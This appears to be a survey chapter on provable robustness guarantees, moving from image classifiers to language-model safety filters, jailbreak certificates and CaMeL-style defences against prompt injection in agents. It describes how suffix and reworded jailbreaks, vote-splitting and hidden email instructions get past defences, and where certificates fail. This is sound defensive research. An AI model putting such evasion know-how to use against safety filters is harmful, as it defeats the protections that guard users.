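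### Bound propagation

A proof needs an upper bound on the damage. Bound propagation finds one by tracking the whole set of allowed images through the network together, layer by layer. For each number the network computes, it records the lowest and highest values that any allowed image might produce.

Take a network with two inputs, the image $(0.6,\,0.3)$, and an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1. The network computes

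$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad m=2h_1+h_2-0.6,$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the correct label beats its rival. For the unaltered image, $m=0.9$.

1. The inputs lie in the ranges $x_1\in[0.5,\,0.7]$ and $x_2\in[0.2,\,0.4]$.
2. The lowest value of $x_1-x_2$ pairs the lowest $x_1$ with the highest $x_2$, and the highest value does the reverse. The range is $[0.1,\,0.5]$. For $x_1+x_2$ it is $[0.7,\,1.1]$.
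3. Replacing negative numbers by 0 changes nothing here, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same ranges.
4. The margin is at least $2\times0.1+0.7-0.6=0.3$.

The bound is positive, so no allowed change can alter the label. The same rule applies at every layer of a larger network. The lower bound comes from multiplying positive weights by the lower ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the upper ends.

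The true minimum of $m$ is 0.5. The bound is lower because it combines the worst case for $h_1$, which occurs at a high $x_2$, with the worst case for $h_2$, which occurs at a low $x_2$, and no single image can have both. With changes of up to 0.2, the bound falls to −0.1 although the true minimum is 0.2, so the network is robust to these changes but the method can't certify it. The bound gets looser with each layer.

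One remedy is to carry formulas forward as well as ranges. In the first example, keeping $h_1$ and $h_2$ as expressions in $x_1$ and $x_2$ until the end gives $m=3x_1-x_2-0.6$ and the exact minimum of 0.5. The other remedy is certified training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the upper bound on the loss rather than the attack's lower bound. CROWN-IBP combines the two. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it to train an 18-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, gradually raising the size of the allowed changes to 8/255.

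### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, bound propagation couldn't handle networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified a different classifier built from the network. This smoothed classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every color value.

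Suppose the network gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ under this noise, and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$,

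$$R=0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16.$$

The proof asks which network would be the worst one consistent with these probabilities. With two labels, the answer is a network that splits the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length $d$, this network still gives the original label with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

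In the example, this is 63% for $d=1$ and falls to 50% at $d\approx1.16$, where the answer may flip. Every other network does at least as well, so the proof holds regardless of the network's layers or weights. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

On a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 is enough to move one value from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so spreading the change evenly over them moves each by less than one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who may move every value by four levels can make a change of length 6.1, which is far larger than the certificate covers.

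Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the top label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then use 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower limit on $p_A$, and take $p_B=1-p_A$. For any image, the chance of issuing a wrong radius is at most 0.1%. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is 99.993%, which gives $R\approx3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$.

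The table shows their results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy, % | Accuracy on unaltered images, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the system has to abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can make it abstain often by choosing changes just inside the certified radius that split the vote.

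### Minimax training that yields a certificate

Both methods so far prove something about a classifier without solving the attacker's problem exactly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the game so that the attacker's problem becomes easy. Instead of a hard limit, the attacker faces a cost $c(z,z_0)$ for changing an image $z_0$ into $z$, and a weight $\gamma$ sets how much the cost matters. The inner maximum is then

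$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\left\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\right\},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights.

Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance. The loss curves upward by at most $L$, and subtracting the penalty contributes a downward curvature of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is greater than $L$, the loss minus the penalty curves downward everywhere, so it has a single peak, and gradient steps lead to it from any starting point.

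Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method can bound how far below the peak the attacker stops. If the gradient there has length $g$, the gap is at most $g^2/(2(\gamma-L))$. For example, with $g=0.01$ and $\gamma-L=1$, the gap is at most 0.00005.

The certificate follows in two lines. By the definition of a maximum, every possible change satisfies

$$\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0).$$

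If an attacker alters a set of test images at an average cost of at most $\rho$, averaging this inequality over the images gives

$$\text{average loss under attack}\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\text{average of }\phi_\gamma.$$

This bound holds for every attacker that stays within the budget, however it finds its changes. It is one half of a duality theorem, under which the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the bound exact.

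For example, let $\ell(z)=\sin z$ and $z_0=0$, so $L=1$, and choose $\gamma=2$. The penalty for a change of size $d$ is then $\gamma d^2/2=d^2$. The attacker's best move is to $z=0.45$, which gives $\phi_\gamma=0.232$. The loss after a change of size $d$ is therefore at most $0.232+d^2$, and this bound is tight at $d=0.45$.

| Largest change allowed | True highest loss | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
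| 0.45 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| 0.6 | 0.565 | 0.592 |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.232 |

The bound is exact at the attacker's best move and grows looser beyond it. In the last row it exceeds 1, the highest value the loss can take, so it is useless there. A lower $\gamma$ would make the bound tight for larger changes, but below $\gamma=1$ a single peak is no longer guaranteed. At $\gamma=1$, the bound is tight for changes of 0.74. The method therefore certifies only small to moderate changes, as Sinha and colleagues say.

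The bound holds for any weights $\theta$ for which one can compute $\phi_\gamma$, even if training didn't reach an equilibrium or aim for robustness. Training makes the bound smaller. Sinha and colleagues prove that their training approaches a point with nearly zero slope, but the certificate doesn't depend on that convergence.

They also extend the bound from a test set to new images drawn from the same source, with high probability over the training data. Unlike the bound for a fixed test set, this one includes an error term. The term shrinks as the training set grows, but they concede that it may be too large for practical use in security.

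The bound limits the average loss, so it is weaker than a certificate for each image. Each misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2$, so if the average loss is at most 0.05, an attacker can cause errors on at most 7.2% of the images. The limit on the attacker's changes is also an average, so the attacker may concentrate them on a few images.

The network must have smooth activation functions, which rules out the common $\max(0,x)$ used in the bound propagation example, and someone has to verify the smoothness. In the MNIST experiment, the inner problem had the required shape for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee did not hold for all of them. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on unaltered digits, and training took five to ten times as long as without an attacker. With a smaller $\gamma$, to defend against larger changes, the method becomes a heuristic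 like the others.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For one MNIST classifier that Croce and Hein tested, these two figures are close. Its developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. A future attack could therefore lower its accuracy on that test by at most another 0.64 points.

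The gap is much wider on harder images. For ImageNet and changes of length 3, the best smoothed classifier of 2019 had a certified accuracy of 12%, while an adversarially trained classifier from the same year kept 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because these are different classifiers, some of the difference may be real robustness that the smoothed one lacked.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that its smoothing method, HyCAS, certifies 24.8% of ImageNet pictures at radius 2.0, compared with 19% for the earlier method of Cohen and colleagues at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, HyCAS certifies 44.3% of images at radius 0.75 and 12.5% at radius 2.0, with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

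The CIFAR-10 figures aren't directly comparable with the 71% on RobustBench, because the attackers there may change every color value by up to 8/255. Such changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so a certificate with radius 2.0 covers all of them. HyCAS therefore proves robustness against the RobustBench attacker for at least 12.5% of the images. This comparison is pessimistic because the certificate also covers many changes that the attacker isn't allowed to make. Bound propagation suits this attacker better, but researchers still mostly use it on small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in testing a seven-layer network, and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it considers changes of only 1/255.

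Certification has also become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and certifies images nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. In the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, have the highest certified accuracy. The paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster than these methods but certifies fewer images.

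## What would count as a certificate for a language model?

The inputs a certificate should cover and the outputs that count as correct are harder to specify for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Adding one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and many replies may be safe. Most existing proofs therefore cover a simpler system, usually a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe before it reaches the chatbot.

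### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who takes a harmful prompt and adds up to $d$ tokens at the end, as GCG does. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works with any safety filter:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
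4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt $P$ and the attacker adds $m\le d$ tokens. Deleting those $m$ tokens leaves exactly $P$, which the filter flags, so the procedure blocks the attack however the attacker found the tokens.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier they trained for the task caught all 120 prompts in its test set.

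The certificate thus proves that the filter and the procedure around it block every short extension of a prompt the filter recognizes. It does not cover how the chatbot answers a prompt that gets through.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a prompt that arrives with 30 tokens, up to six of them added by the attacker.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter runs |
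|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Anywhere, in separate places | 768,212 |

In the last case, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt for six tokens, even with the small classifier.

Erase-and-check also has to block some harmless prompts. Deleting the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that any good filter flags, so any system that blocks every short extension of that request must block the shelter question too. Unlike a small change to an image's pixels, a small addition to a text can change the correct answer. In practice, the procedure still let through at least 97% of harmless prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

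The certificate does not cover an attacker who adds 21 tokens when $d=20$, or one who rewords the request. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defenses on jailbreaks that read as ordinary text, such as role-play. These jailbreaks contain no added string that can be removed to expose a plain harmful request, and erasing more tokens did not change how often they worked.

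### Smoothing for text

Randomized smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by a vote over noisy copies, has versions for text. Suppose a detector makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token with probability $\beta$, and flags the prompt if the filter flags more than half of the copies. An attacker replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $\beta^r$ the noise hides all of them, and the copy looks just like a copy of the original. In the remaining cases we assume the worst. If the filter flagged a share $p$ of the original's copies, it still flags at least

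$$p-(1-\beta^r).$$

With $p=0.99$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound is 0.52 for six replaced tokens and 0.47 for seven, so the certificate covers six. But the filter has to recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens. If the noise hides only half of the tokens, the bound is 0.49 for a single replacement, which is too low for a certificate.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, compute the best bound of this type for several kinds of noise. Using random token replacements, they certified a GPT-4o safety detector against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A Llama-3-8B detector was certified against an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the input.

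Chen and colleagues also attacked randomized defenses on three small chat models with 20-token suffixes, and the models still refused 62% to 88% of the time. They don't believe the models are that robust. They think the randomness obstructs the search for attacks, much as misleading gradients did for image classifiers. Proven robustness remains far below the robustness observed under attack.

SmoothLLM, an earlier method, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the chatbot's replies. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that the attack string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever $k$ or more of its characters change. One can then calculate the probability that a single copy defeats the attack. If that probability is 80%, at least half of ten copies defeat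 the attack with probability 99.4%.

But the assumption is about the attack, and nobody can check it for attacks that don't exist yet. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces it with a more realistic, probabilistic version fitted to GCG and PAIR, but a new attack might not behave like those two.

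Published certificates can also be wrong. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2026) reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for a method that shows the model 70% of the prompt's tokens in each copy. If the attacker changes one token, 70% of the copies contain it, so a classifier that answers "safe" whenever it sees that token will produce a "safe" majority even for a harmful prompt. Vote counts alone therefore cannot certify robustness to even one changed token at this setting.

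The theorem's condition is too weak for its proof. If $\rho$ is the share of copies without a changed token, the theorem requires a gap between the two vote shares of more than $1-2\rho$, but the proof needs more than $2-2\rho$. With $\rho=0.3$, the gap would have to be more than 1.4, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1. The method may still be a good defense, since it cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% in the paper's tests.

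All of these certificates cover a single prompt. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to conversations. If each turn stays safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever the attacker does, the guaranteed probability that all ten turns of a conversation stay safe is only 0.60.

One of their improvements assumes that, with probability at least $\beta$ per turn, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. This is a stricter requirement than staying safe, so its worst-case probability can't be higher than the figure it is meant to improve on. Any apparent gain must come from the estimates, and they estimate $\beta$ by sampling. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits, such as five changed characters, not attacks that work through meaning.

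### Statistical bounds

A developer can bound the failure rate of the whole chatbot, with all its filters and settings, by testing it on randomly sampled prompts. If the chatbot fails on a random prompt with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

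This works for any model and any property that a judge can score, and it requires no knowledge of the network. But the bound depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to erase-and-check. The small classifier caught all 120 test prompts, which shows only that it would miss fewer than about 2.5% of new prompts from the same source.

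The main limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution the test prompts came from, and an attacker changes that distribution by choosing the prompts. If the model always fails on one prompt in 100,000, 3,000 random tests have a 97% chance of missing every such prompt, but an attacker who finds one can raise the failure rate from 0.001% to 100% by reusing it.

Sampling from a learned attacker is more informative. If a frozen attacker fails 3,000 times in a row against a frozen defender, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.1%. Establishing the same bound for 100 attackers, at the same overall confidence, takes about 7,600 tests each, and the developer has to choose the attackers before seeing the results. If an attacker keeps learning from its failures, it becomes a new attacker, and the old tests don't bound its success rate.

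### Certificates for games

In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) bound exploitability without exploring the whole game. They represent the game as a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. Where they stop exploring, they need only lower and upper bounds on the payoffs that could follow.

Take a defender policy $\pi$ and an attacker policy $\mu$. Let $\underline V$ be the defender's expected payoff when every unexplored position pays its lower bound, and $\overline V$ the payoff when each pays its upper bound. The worst case for $\pi$ is then at least $\min_{\mu'}\underline V(\pi,\mu')$, and the value of the game is at most $\max_{\pi'}\overline V(\pi',\mu)$. It follows that

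$$\text{exploitability of }\pi\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}\overline V(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'}\underline V(\pi,\mu').$$

Suppose the attacker in the inspection game can also use an audio file, and nobody has tested what happens when it does. If the defender can lose at most 0.3 to a payload in audio, the defender's fair coin toss still guarantees −0.5, because the attacker does better with text or images. The attacker's own coin toss keeps any defender from getting more than −0.5. This limit equals the guarantee, which certifies the defender's coin toss as optimal without any audio tests. If the defender could lose as much as 1 to a payload in audio, the guarantee would drop to −1 and the bound on exploitability would be 0.5.

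A later paper, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020), covers games that the developer can only play from the start and whose chance probabilities are unknown. Its algorithm solves the explored part of the game twice, once with optimistic payoffs and once with pessimistic ones. It then plays a game in which both sides follow their optimistic strategies, adds the new positions to the tree, and repeats. Because it estimates the chance probabilities from experience, it widens the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error, and the certificate holds with high probability.

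The bound on exploitability shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$ with the number of games $t$, and no algorithm can do much better. In tests on a bidding game with 54,421 positions and a small poker game with 166,366, the algorithm found useful certificates in fewer games than there were positions.

How small a certificate can be depends on the game. If the players alternate, see everything and face no chance events, about $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ possible endings can be enough. But in one repeated version of matching pennies, where only one player learns what the other did, a good certificate has to include nearly the whole game tree.

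Certification is hard when the attacker's moves are prompts, even without hidden information. If the attacker writes one prompt and the defender gives one reply, a certificate needs only one good reply per prompt, which is much less work than checking every possible reply. But it still needs a good reply for every prompt, unless payoff bounds cover many prompts at once.

Those bounds are missing for language models. Listing the attacker's moves is easy, since the tree can branch one token at a time, but the lower bound for a half-written prompt must hold for every way of finishing it. Without a proof, the only safe bound is the payoff of a harmful reply, and one unexplored branch with that bound lowers the whole guarantee to the minimum. Proofs about filters could help. If a filter provably blocks every way of finishing the prompt, that branch has the payoff of a refusal and needs no exploring.

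### How much checking does a proof need?

In October 2026, La Malfa and colleagues proved lower bounds for detecting mosaic attacks, whose pieces are harmless on their own. In one model, a watchman has stored $N$ pieces of a conversation. When a new prompt arrives, the watchman must decide whether any subset of the stored pieces combines with it to form something harmful, and can test one subset at a time.

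If harm follows no pattern, testing one subset gives no information about the others, and the only harmful subset may be the last one tested. Exact detection therefore takes $2^N$ queries in the worst case for $N$ pieces, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 pieces. Randomized methods that may be wrong a third of the time still need about a third as many queries.

This bound depends entirely on the lack of structure. If adding pieces never makes a harmful collection harmless, one query about all $N$ pieces shows whether any collection of them is harmful. This assumption seems reasonable for information, since an extra fact doesn't make a weapon recipe safe. A judge model is less certain to behave this way, because it might fail to detect a recipe buried in a long text.

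Their other result compares certifying safety with learning to do well on typical cases. Suppose that, out of 100 pieces, an unknown set of five is harmful whenever all five appear together, and that each labeled example contains at most ten pieces. There are about 75 million possible sets of five, and each example can test at most 252 of them. Identifying the harmful set with 95% reliability takes at least 284,000 examples. Getting 99% of typical cases right with the same reliability takes only about 2,100 examples if computing time is unlimited.

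A developer with too few examples can still be safe by refusing more. With 10,000 examples, a monitor that has a 95% chance of flagging the harmful set must also refuse, on average, about 88% of the harmless sets of five.

Structure and better access also help here. If the learner may test collections of 99 pieces, 100 queries are enough. Each query leaves out one piece, and if the remaining pieces are no longer harmful, the omitted piece belongs to the set.

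*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) proves a limit on defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Suppose the rewriting leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Suppose also that a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt at the safety threshold. The defense leaves the whole series unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the prompt at the threshold unchanged. Under stronger assumptions, some clearly unsafe prompts get through as well. The theorem doesn't apply to safety training, changes of architecture, or defenses that give up some usefulness, such as erase-and-check, which blocks the question about the shelter.

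### Guarantees by system design

Developers of agents that read emails and web pages can limit what an attack can make the system do, without needing to know how the model will respond to the attack. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

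Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to Bob, and someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward them elsewhere. The plan contains one email to one recipient, and nothing in the notes can add a second. The attacker might still edit the document where the agent looks up Bob's address, so the interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before it sends anything.

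If the interpreter is correct, this guarantee means that no tool call violates the policy, whatever the length or wording of the untrusted text. Unlike a certificate for a network, it doesn't depend on either model's weights, so it still holds after retraining. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that most other defenses use a language model as the check, so an attacker can target the check and the model it protects together. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the approach to multi-agent systems.

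The guarantee does not prove that the models' outputs are correct. The model that reads the notes may still return a false summary, and the user may act on it. The planning model may write a bad plan. The policy, which people have to write, may allow something harmful. CaMeL's design also assumes the user is trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks.

CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some of the language's features make it hard to prove where information flows. It recommends a purpose-built language. *CaMeLoT* instead adds a way to verify plans before they run, using temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

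### What could co-training contribute?

Co-training could strengthen several of these proofs, but it can't replace them. For erase-and-check, co-training with an attacker that rewords the harmful request would help a lot, because whenever the filter learns to recognize a new wording, the certificate extends to every short addition to that wording. An attacker that writes gibberish suffixes would be of no use, since the certificate already covers them.

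A smoothed detector needs a filter that recognizes harmful requests when most of the words are missing or wrong. Training the filter on noisy copies of a learned attacker's prompts could raise its share of correct votes, which would increase the number of changes the certificate covers. For statistical bounds, prompts sampled from the frozen attacker are a harder and more relevant test than a fixed list.

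A game certificate needs a good policy for each side, which co-training is meant to find. The trained attacker also shows which parts of the game tree to explore first, but payoff bounds for the unexplored parts would still have to come from another source. A guarantee from system design holds however the models behave, so co-training can only improve what the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the accuracy of summaries. An attacker could also search for harmful actions that the system's policy allows.

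A learned attacker may help most in the search for harmful combinations. The search takes as many as 284,000 examples because nearly all of them show only that some collection is harmless. If the attacker finds one harmful collection of ten pieces, ten more queries, each leaving out a different piece, identify the five that matter. This works so well because the example has only one harmful set. A real system may have many, and finding one doesn't show how many are left.
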